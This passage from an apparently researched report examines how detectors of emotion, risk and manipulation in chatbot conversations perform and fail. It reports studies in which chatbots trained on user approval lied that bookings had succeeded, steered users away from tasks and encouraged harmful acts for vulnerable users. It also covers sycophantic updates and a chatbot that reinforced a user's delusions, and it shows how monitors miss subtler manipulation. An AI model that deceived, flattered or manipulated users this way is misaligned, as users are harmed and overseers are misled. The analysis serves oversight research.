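The correction makes long and short conversations easier to compare, but it can't show which flags are right. It also lowers the score of a long conversation with one truly alarming message, so an overseer who looked only for high scores could miss someone who mentions suicide once in 200 messages.

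However, errors within one conversation are rarely independent. A detector that misreads a user's dialect or dark humour will probably misread it again a few messages later. Suppose all the errors fall in 5 percent of the harmless conversations, where the detector wrongly flags one message in five. The average error rate is still 1 percent per message, but the detector now flags only about 5 percent of the 200-message conversations instead of 87 percent.

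So when errors are dependent, the detector wrongly marks fewer people in long conversations, but a second check is less useful. The people it still marks are worse off, because each collects about 40 false flags, which look like strong evidence. Requiring at least ten flagged messages would clear nearly every harmless conversation if errors were independent, but it would clear almost none of these people's conversations. They would also be likely to get flags in their next conversation, because they would write in the same way.

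### OpenAI's estimates of rare problems

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious problems. The table gives these estimates, and its last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, the number OpenAI's chief executive had recently given.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
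|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row.

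The percentages are so small that the detector's errors could account for much of them. If the 0.07 percent for psychosis or mania were simply the share of users flagged, and the system wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, about 70 percent of the flagged users would be false alarms. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI didn't publish the detector's false-positive rate or recall, or say whether it had corrected for either kind of error, so the true number could be well above or below the estimate.

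OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results for such rare events, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time when judging whether the chatbot's responses were desirable. This shows that experts often disagree even when they can read the exchange. The percentages don't measure how accurately the system identifies users with psychosis or emotional attachment.

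Critics objected to how OpenAI produced and presented the estimates. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) lists the main complaints: OpenAI didn't explain why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, and it gave few details of its method. OpenAI also didn't commit to regular updates and warned that later figures might not be comparable. The critics want consistent criteria and repeated measurements so that the public can tell whether harm is falling.

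Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, as saying that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI released these estimates as it announced that it had cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80 percent. The figures may be right, but outsiders can't check them without the method and some labelled examples.

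Later figures can't show whether the estimates were right because they measure other things. Users reportedly seek life advice in 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations, but that is an ordinary use of ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues counted potentially disempowering conversations, which can involve users who aren't emotionally attached to Claude.

### What overseers can do with an imprecise detector

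An imprecise detector can help to track trends, because an overseer can see that the number of flags is rising without knowing which flags are right. Researchers have already used language models in this way. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 825,000 interactions donated by 300 users, and found that people increasingly treated ChatGPT as a companion and disclosed more personal data. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to become more common, especially after May 2025. They couldn't tell why, but different kinds of users may have begun to send ratings.

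Trends are also hard to interpret when exploitation is rare, because a small change in the false-positive rate can look like a change in exploitation. In the example with a 5 percent false-positive rate, the detector flags 5.09 percent of all conversations. If exploitation doubled from 1 to 2 conversations in 1,000, the detector would flag 5.17 percent. If exploitation stayed the same but the false-positive rate rose from 5 to 5.1 percent, the detector would flag 5.18 percent. A new slang term or an update to the judge could easily cause such a rise.

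An overseer who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them:

true base rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With 5.085 percent flagged, this gives (0.05085 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.001, the correct answer. But the overseer has to know *f* precisely. If the real false-positive rate were 5 percent and the overseer believed it was 4.9, the formula would give more than twice the true number of exploitative conversations. A company that wants to track a trend should therefore keep the same judge and prompts, and have people label a fresh random sample from time to time.

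Low precision is also acceptable when flags are used to choose conversations for review. With a precision of 1.8 percent, a reviewer has to read about 56 flagged conversations to find one exploitative case, compared with 1,000 picked at random. That is much less reading for a researcher who wants examples to study, but the reviewer still reads about 55 harmless and often very personal conversations for each real case, so the overseer needs the users' consent or strong privacy protection.

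The exploitative conversations that the detector misses are much harder to find. In the example, it misses 100 among the roughly 949,000 conversations it doesn't flag, so a reviewer would have to read about 9,500 of those to find one. An overseer can't confirm a recall of 90 percent without a lot of reading, and may be tempted to report only precision, which takes far less.

Interventions need more care because they affect a particular person. Acting on a flag does more good than harm on average if the detector's precision is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*), where *B* is the good a correct intervention does and *C* is the harm a mistaken one does. If an unnecessary message with a helpline number does a hundredth as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold is about 1 percent, so even the detector with a precision of 1.8 percent passes. If wrongly locking someone out of an account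 does as much harm as a correct lockout does good, the threshold is 50 percent. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but for most plausible values, restricting a user requires much higher precision than offering a helpline.

Contacting a friend or relative is also a serious step, because it can reveal a private crisis or cause an unnecessary one. In October 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the technology newsletter Platformer that the company was exploring ways to make it easier for users to message an emergency contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature it released the following May, in which software doesn't decide alone whether to notify the contact.

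An adult user must first choose a contact, who has to accept the role. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. The contact receives a short message only if the reviewers see a serious concern, and the message contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

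These safeguards suit a system in which most flags are false, because users agree in advance, a person checks each flag, and the message reveals little if the reviewers are wrong. But human review doesn't remove the problem of rare cases. If reviewers approved 90 percent of the real cases flagged in the example and wrongly approved 1 percent of the false flags, they would send about 1,310 messages, of which 62 percent would be right. If they wrongly approved 5 percent, that share would fall to 24 percent.

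Trusted Contact also probably has an easier task than a detector of exploitation, manipulation or dependence would. People at risk of self-harm sometimes say so, and a trained reviewer can recognise it from their words. A reviewer judging whether a chatbot has exploited someone's loneliness would have to examine the chatbot's conduct and perhaps months of the user's history. OpenAI doesn't state how many automated flags its reviewers reject, which would let outsiders estimate the precision of the automated stage.

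## What happens when emotion scores are used: training effects, misuse and law

A detector can become less accurate once a company starts acting on its scores, which would undermine the fifth premise, that scores remain informative once they are used.

### How a score loses its meaning

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. With a chatbot, this can happen in five steps:

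1. The company picks a score that software can calculate for every conversation, such as how cheerful the user sounds at the end.
2. The chatbot writes several replies to the same message, and the software scores the result of each.
3. A training algorithm makes the replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
4. Some of the high-scoring replies helped the user. Others flattered them, hid bad news or changed the subject. The score doesn't distinguish between them, so training reinforces them all.
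5. If flattery is easier to produce than real help, its share grows. The average score rises while users are no better off.

Suppose the model generates four possible replies to the man whose café plan leaves out the rent, and each is scored by how cheerful it leaves him. The two that mention the rent score 0.4 and 0.5, a vaguely encouraging one scores 0.7, and one that calls the plan brilliant scores 0.8. Both replies that mention the rent fall below the average of 0.6, so training makes them less likely, although nobody told the model to avoid the subject.

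Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, link a model's growing agreement with users to a gap in average reward between replies that agree and replies that don't. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) adds that people often reward comfort and agreement together, so a model trained on their ratings learns to endorse a belief when it should only comfort the person who holds it.

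Training a chatbot on a score also makes the score less useful for monitoring. Suppose 100 conversations a day are exploitative, and a detector finds the 60 in which the user sounds upset. After training, 100 are still exploitative, but the user sounds upset in only 10, so the company sees flagged cases fall by more than 80 percent.

### Models trained on users' approval

In an early demonstration, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users rather than on emotion scores (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They repeated the cycle of conversations, ratings and training until the ratings stopped improving.

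In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to avoid complaints by steering users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

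In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice. It identified them from descriptions of their character, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The clearest commercial case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) describes a reported case in which a user had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the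 walls, and ChatGPT told the user it was proud of them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and released the update based on the users' response.

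This case shows that approval from real users, as well as simulated ones, can mislead a company. It doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings, because OpenAI had also changed the model's memory and added fresher data, and it offered its explanation only as an early assessment. By July 2025, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes, so Georgetown Law could not tell whether they worked.

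### Emotion scores as a reward

Researchers have since trained chatbots directly on emotion scores. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a language model play users with 500 different profiles and problems. After each reply, the simulated user updated an emotion score on a scale of 0 to 100. The chatbot's reward was the final score divided by 100. Its instructions were "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer".

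The chatbot, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on an emotional support benchmark, close to the best commercial models of the time. Praise and expressions of empathy became much more common during training, while advice and analysis of the user's problem remained rare. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned genuine empathy rather than reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better.

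Their evidence for this is weak. They show that the model didn't raise its score just by writing longer replies, but it could have raised it by flattering people. The benchmark also uses the same kind of simulated user that supplied the reward, so a chatbot that had only learned to please this simulator would score well.

Other researchers reward individual replies. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply that leaves a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, regardless of how the conversation ends. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) rewards a reply for improving the user's emotion more than alternative replies would have. False reassurance could score well on either measure if the harm appears only later.

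In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether an emotion reward teaches a model to flatter. They noticed that 24.6 percent of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Using the same profiles and small Qwen model, they changed only the share of these users, from none to half. The chatbot couldn't see which users wanted validation.

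They then gave each trained model 1,000 Reddit posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had found half of these people at fault. A model's reply counted as an endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and attributed no fault to them.

The original model endorsed 34 percent of the at-fault posters. Training without validation-seekers left that figure at 34 to 36 percent, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by about 3 points, or 4 according to a second judge. Endorsement rose almost as much for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points on average) as for those who made no request (13 points).

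The model might have become worse at recognising fault, or it might have become readier to reassure everyone. Signal-detection theory can separate these explanations. If *H* is the share of blameless posters that the model endorses and *F* is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, then:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means it endorses people more readily. The original model endorsed 61 percent of blameless posters, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of 0.07. The trends that Zhang and colleagues measured imply that, if half the users sought validation, the model would endorse about 79 percent of blameless posters and 49 percent of at-fault ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −0.4. The trained model would therefore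 still distinguish the two groups at least as well as before, but would reassure people in both more often.

The result without validation-seekers is the best evidence for emotion rewards, because it shows they don't always cause flattery. But a company can't count on its users not seeking validation, since people tend to rate flattering replies more highly. Replacing the emotion score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation didn't solve the problem. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the gap between training with half validation-seekers and training with none was 13 points with the rating and 17 with the emotion score.

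The controlled experiments cover small models, simulated users and one kind of question, and the size of the effect varied between training runs. Zhang and colleagues also tested publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable models endorsed a larger share of the at-fault posters who asked for honesty than their original versions did. For one of them, Kardia-R1, the share rose from 30 to 64 percent. These models also differ from their originals in other ways, so the emotion reward may not be the only cause.

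### Whether a separate monitor avoids the problem

If a company kept its emotion detector out of training and used it only to check the finished chatbot, the chatbot would get no direct reward for raising the detector's score. The score could still rise along with whatever the company does reward. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the ratings of whole conversations correlated at 0.76 with emotion scores that the rater never saw. Similarly, a chatbot trained to earn thumbs up will probably leave many users sounding cheerful, so it would score well on a separate mood detector.

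OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o. It ran a trial with a small group of users, separate from training, but the trial measured whether people liked the model, which was one of the things training had rewarded.

Using a monitor to choose the training data can make the remaining harm harder to find. Williams and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead talked more people out of booking. GPT-4o-mini could recognise open encouragement of drug use but often missed this subtler steering. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced harm in the therapy setting, yet it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests.

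A separate monitor works better if it has information that the reward lacks. Zhang and colleagues could detect the increase in flattery because they knew whom Reddit had found at fault. A company could detect false claims about bookings by checking the booking records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) supports this approach with simulations of small neural networks. As training raised the share of answers that an automatic checker accepted, the share of correct answers eventually fell. Auditing more of the wrongly accepted answers from the start left fewer of them at the end.

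Even a monitor kept out of training can lose accuracy when users change how they write, as one user in the study by Quan and colleagues did. Someone who doesn't want to be sent a helpline number could present their own despair as a scene for a novel. Little research has measured how often people do this, but those most worried about the consequences of being flagged have the strongest reason to hide what they feel.

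### The same score can protect or exploit

If a detector estimates that a user is lonely, a chatbot could use that score to suggest calling a friend or to give the user a reason to keep talking. A company that earns more when people stay longer has an incentive to choose the second, even if it built the detector for safety.

Training can also produce this kind of targeting without anyone planning it. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot that used signs of vulnerability to select which users to encourage. Zhang and colleagues gave their model information during training about which users wanted validation. The model endorsed at least 96 percent of posters who said they wanted it, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely than the original model to endorse at-fault posters with other goals. A detector that passes its estimates to the chatbot might have a similar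 effect, although neither team tested that.

Companies may also be slow to act on findings when doing so could reduce use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI and MIT found the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Afterward, safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break, but the company set the idea aside for months. Commercial pressure is one possible reason, but some employees also thought the study was too small and poorly designed.

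An overseer can reduce the risk by keeping emotion scores away from the chatbot, its training data, and the advertising and engagement teams. An outside auditor would need to check this separation, because users can't see where their scores go.

### Privacy and consent

Emotion detection creates new personal information. Someone who asks for help with a difficult email may not realise that the company has also stored an estimate of their distress. Agreeing to a check for suicide risk doesn't mean agreeing to a permanent emotional record, or to the use of that record in advertising. Users also discuss relatives, partners and colleagues who never agreed to this analysis.

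Regulators worry most about emotion detection in workplaces and schools, because consent means little when someone would lose their job or their place on a course by refusing. They were already restricting it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, before the AI Act applied. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which Budapest Bank used AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. Hungary's data protection authority found that the bank had broken several GDPR rules and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

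The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and didn't explicitly classify them as biometric. The GDPR can therefore restrict emotion detection even when the data fall outside the AI Act's narrower rules, which matters for chatbots because most people type to them.

### The European Union's AI Act

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as their face, voice or movements. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* state that inferring emotions from the content of written text doesn't count, but inferring them from the way someone types does. The definition therefore covers a detector that analyses the user's tone of voice, but not an LLM judge that reads typed messages. The guidelines' example of written text is an article,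 so it is less clear whether transcripts of spoken conversations are excluded too. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding.

The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines. The exception covers certified medical devices used for therapy, for example, but not software that monitors employees for stress, burnout or depression. The table applies the guidelines to several uses.

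| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| An LLM judge labels the mood of typed chatbot messages | Not emotion recognition |
| A call centre detects anger in customers' voices | Allowed, but high-risk |
| A call centre detects anger in its employees' voices | Banned |
| An employer infers stress from how staff type | Banned |
| A learner chooses a language app that reads emotions from the voice | Allowed, but high-risk |
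| A school requires its students to use that app | Banned |

"High-risk" systems are legal but must meet extra requirements, such as human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields including biometrics, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, explains that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and extended the list of banned practices from eight to ten. The existing bans on emotion inference and harmful manipulation therefore remain in force. The two new bans cover sexual or intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI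 Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The ban on manipulation, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, applies to typed and spoken conversations alike. It requires all of the following:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
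- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An emotion score can't establish any of these conditions. It might support a claim of psychological harm, but a regulator would still need the chatbot's messages and evidence of what the person would otherwise have done. Deceiving a grieving user into spending their savings might cause significant harm, while delaying someone's goodbye by a minute probably doesn't, even if the companion's message is plainly manipulative.

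A separate ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness and grief aren't on that list, although a lonely user may also be a child, disabled or poor.

### State laws in the United States

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's law, in force since that November, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer them to crisis services. It also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

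California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many referrals they made, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

Both laws require operators to respond to what users say about suicide or self-harm, which they can do without a general emotion detector. As passed, neither law requires operators to detect manipulation, sycophancy or emotional dependence, so an operator could comply with both without ever checking whether its companion chatbot uses guilt to stop people from leaving.

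## Detecting manipulation in what the chatbot says

When a companion chatbot guilt-trips someone who wants to leave, the guilt trip is in the chatbot's message regardless of how the user feels about it. An overseer can therefore look for the tactic itself with a tactic classifier, which is software that labels manipulative moves in the chatbot's messages. Like the newest emotion detectors, it is usually a language model with a prompt.

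### How to specify a tactic classifier

The developer has to choose which tactics to detect, define each one and decide how much of the conversation the classifier receives. In an invented example, a woman tells her companion app that she is going to bed, and it replies, "Already? I've waited all day for you. My half-price offer ends at midnight, so stay and decide with me first."

| Tactic | Definition | Label | Evidence |
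|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-tripping | The message tries to make the user feel guilty for not doing what the chatbot wants | Yes | "I've waited all day for you" |
| Pressure to stay | The user has signalled that they are leaving, and the message pushes them to continue | Yes | "stay and decide with me first" |
| False urgency | The message invents a deadline | Unclear | "ends at midnight" |

The classifier can label the guilt trip from the reply alone. To label the pressure to stay, it also needs the woman's last message, which shows that she was leaving. Nothing in the conversation shows whether the deadline is real, so the classifier would need the company's price list to label it.

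None of these labels depends on how the woman feels, but a carelessly worded definition can make her feelings matter. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) defines guilt-tripping as inducing guilt in someone for not wanting to comply. Taken literally, this would mean the companion did not guilt-trip the woman if she laughed and went to bed. Defining the tactic as an attempt to induce guilt avoids the problem.

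A definition can also be too narrow. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) has its classifier identify brand bias by an obvious imbalance, such as several sentences about one option and only one about the other. A chatbot could pass this test by giving two hotels equal space but leaving out one hotel's bad reviews.

### Tests on scripted manipulation

To get examples of manipulation, Contro and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B write entire conversations, including the user's side. Each prompt described a scenario, such as a family going through airport security, and an outcome to steer the user towards, such as paying for a faster queue. The researchers also told the model either to use one of seven manipulation tactics, to be persuasive, or to be helpful. Seven people who had passed a screening test then judged 553 of the conversations.

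The annotators saw manipulation in 84 percent of the conversations where the model was told to use a manipulative tactic, and in 10 percent of those where it was told only to be helpful. The figure was 75 percent when the model was told to be persuasive, so a company that asks for a persuasive sales chatbot may get a manipulative one. Gaslighting was the most common tactic in these conversations, at 56 percent. That may partly reflect a broad definition, which covers making users doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the chatbot's advice, something a blunt but honest adviser could also do.

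Contro and colleagues then compared large language models, which received only a prompt, with small models trained on the annotators' labels. Averaged over the seven tactics and a general label for manipulation, the best large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 0.62, and the best small model, built on BERT, had 0.61. The small model's result matters for privacy because a user could run such a model on their own device.

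On the general label alone, Gemini scored 0.91 and the small model 0.81, but a program that called every conversation manipulative would score 0.80. This is because the published counts imply that annotators saw manipulation in about two thirds of the conversations. The counts also imply that Gemini wrongly flagged roughly three in ten of the harmless conversations. Contro and colleagues conclude that such detectors are not yet reliable enough for real oversight.

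Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a classifier while people were talking to a chatbot. They had 150 Americans use a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. For ten of its 28 replies, they gave the chatbot scripted instructions to use a "dark pattern", a technique that steers people against their own interests. The five kinds were sycophancy, brand bias, claims to human experience, harmful advice and "sneaking" (slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised).

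GPT-4o improvised the wording, so the two lead authors checked 150 of its replies without knowing which ones were scripted to contain a dark pattern. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 scripted replies (88 percent) and in 2 of the 99 neutral ones. Both found one in the same 40 scripted replies (78 percent).

The classifier, Llama 3.3 70B, had matched the script on 92 percent of replies when the researchers chose it from nine candidates. During the experiment it matched on only about 80 percent. For the average participant, it flagged 8.7 of the ten scripted dark patterns and 4.4 of the 18 neutral replies. About a third of its flags were therefore on neutral replies, and most of those were probably false, since the human coders found so few dark patterns in neutral replies.

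Even this result may overstate how well the classifier works, because its definitions closely matched the script. Under the script, the chatbot had to describe one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in one plain sentence, which is the imbalance the classifier had instructions to find. A company that wanted to hide its bias would make the difference harder to detect.

### Whether warnings protect people

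In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, some participants had a cartoon dog beside the chat. When the classifier reported a dark pattern, the dog barked, named the suspected kind and asked the user to reconsider. People who could dismiss the warning followed 53.7 percent of the steered suggestions, while people with no dog or other help followed 71.7 percent. The chatbot favoured a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price, which was chosen by 13 percent of people who could dismiss the warning and 50 percent of people without help.

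When people had to type a reply to each warning, compliance was 63.0 percent, which was not significantly different from either of the other two groups. Compliance was lower, at about 60 percent, among people who were taught about dark patterns beforehand, but that difference wasn't significant either. With 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

The experiment also had no group for which the dog barked at random. A bark might make people more cautious even when the classifier is wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that accurate detection caused the drop in compliance.

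In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of warnings when the labels are as accurate as possible. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful goal, such as nudging people who asked about managing their money towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants saw warnings from the third reply onwards. The warnings tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could open a reply to see the words that applied the pressure and the hidden goal.

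Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without warnings and 3.3 points with them, or 78 percent less.

The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice in these warnings without using a detector. Smith and colleagues used this method because a classifier that had only the text failed in a pilot. Their result therefore shows what good labels could achieve if an overseer had them. The warnings also revealed the hidden goal and told people that the chatbot could be manipulative, which may explain much of the effect.

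Participants' messages in the same experiment would have given an emotion detector few signals. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from the people who received warnings. Only 7 percent showed disbelief, discomfort or hostility, while 40.5 percent offered no resistance at all. Similarly, participants in the AI Watchdog study had a button for flagging suspicious messages, but 80 percent never used it on a scripted dark pattern.

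Counting manipulative cues doesn't measure harm, though. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares how often models used these cues with how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. More cues did not necessarily make manipulation more successful, and some cues were associated with less change. An overseer who ranked chatbots by number of flagged messages could therefore rate an ineffective manipulator as worse than an effective one.

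### How companions respond to vulnerable users

A chatbot can also do harm without using any recognisable tactic, for instance by agreeing with a lonely user that all their friends despise them. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore examined every kind of reply that companion chatbots give to vulnerable users. They sorted users' messages into five categories: distress about an event, inner distress, requests for help, strong beliefs about oneself or the world, and messages with no sign of vulnerability.

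The researchers sorted chatbot replies into seven categories: advice; follow-up questions; warmth; validation of feelings; agreement with a belief; pushback, setting boundaries or referring the user elsewhere; and everything else. Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 47,000 messages from conversations with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

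When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was much more likely than Replika or Character.AI to give advice. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its conversations involved many different characters. Some of these differences may come from how the conversations were collected, since users donated the Replika and Character.AI conversations, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study.

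In that study, 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. The probability that the model responded to inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Pushback, boundaries and referrals, counted together, became more common, but pushback accounted for only 8 percent of the increase.

No single message would reveal such a change, so the study is a good reason to monitor a chatbot's conduct over time. It is harder to tell whether the change was harmful, because GPT-4.1 could remember earlier sessions and may have needed to ask fewer questions, and referring a distressed person to outside help is sometimes the right response. The labels only describe what the chatbot did, so someone still has to decide whether it was wrong.

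This kind of audit also has one of emotion detection's problems, because it relies on a model to infer the user's state from text. The model could classify someone who hides their distress behind "I'm fine, honestly" as not vulnerable.

The classifier also recognised only 29 to 34 percent of the chatbot replies that the researchers had put in the category for pushback, boundaries and referrals. If 30 of a companion's 100 replies were of this kind, the classifier would find about 10 of them, and the companion would look far more accommodating than it was.

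### The Allan Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had made a great mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation lasted about 300 hours and exceeded a million words. Brooks stopped believing these claims after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, as Nolan reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025).

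Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. These tools were open classifiers from the OpenAI and MIT research project that also produced the EmoClassifiers. *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* (Landymore) reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent for affirming that he was unique.

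Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

The 85 percent figure is alarming, but without a comparison to ordinary conversations, we can't tell from it whether the classifier would have singled Brooks out. His conversation would stand out clearly if the same classifier marked 10 percent of ChatGPT's messages to people who wanted help with spreadsheets, but hardly at all if it marked 80 percent. Agreement is also often justified, as when a chatbot confirms that a user's correct formula is correct.

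An even better comparison would be with long, enthusiastic conversations that did no harm, such as those of an amateur mathematician whose proof was sound. If those conversations also scored 85 percent, the classifier would be detecting enthusiasm.

Moore and colleagues' study of delusional conversations has the same gap. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages in the logs showed signs of sycophancy, which is close to Adler's result. But all 19 users had reported harm, and Moore and colleagues say their codes aren't meant to be unique to delusional conversations.

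A high rate in ordinary conversations would still be useful to the company. It would mean that its model was sycophantic, which the company could fix without working out which users were in trouble. The company could measure the rate by running the classifier on a random sample of conversations before and after each update.

### Agreement between raters and across languages

Tactic classifiers, like emotion detectors, depend on human judgements for training or checking. The table shows how well people agreed with each other in these studies and how well the software's labels matched their judgements. Kappa (κ) and alpha (α) both correct for chance agreement, but the studies used different categories, so small differences between rows mean little.

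| Study | What people labelled | People with each other | Software with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Any scripted dark pattern in a reply | κ 0.78 | not tested |
| Chu and colleagues | Users' states and chatbots' responses | κ 0.66 | κ 0.59 and 0.70 |
| Contro and colleagues | Any manipulation in a conversation | α 0.61 | F1 0.91 |
| Contro and colleagues | Guilt-tripping in a conversation | α 0.23 | F1 0.61 |
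| Moore and colleagues | 28 features of delusional conversations | κ 0.61 | κ 0.57 |
| Smith and colleagues | Tactics of a chatbot with a hidden goal | κ 0.35 to 0.49 | κ 0.01 to 0.11 |

People agree fairly well on whether a conversation is manipulative, but much less on which tactic it contains. Software agreed least with people when the chatbot was hiding its purpose, which is the case an overseer most needs to catch. Overall, these figures are no better than those for emotions, since Labat and colleagues' annotators also had an alpha of 0.61 when they labelled emotions in customer service chats.

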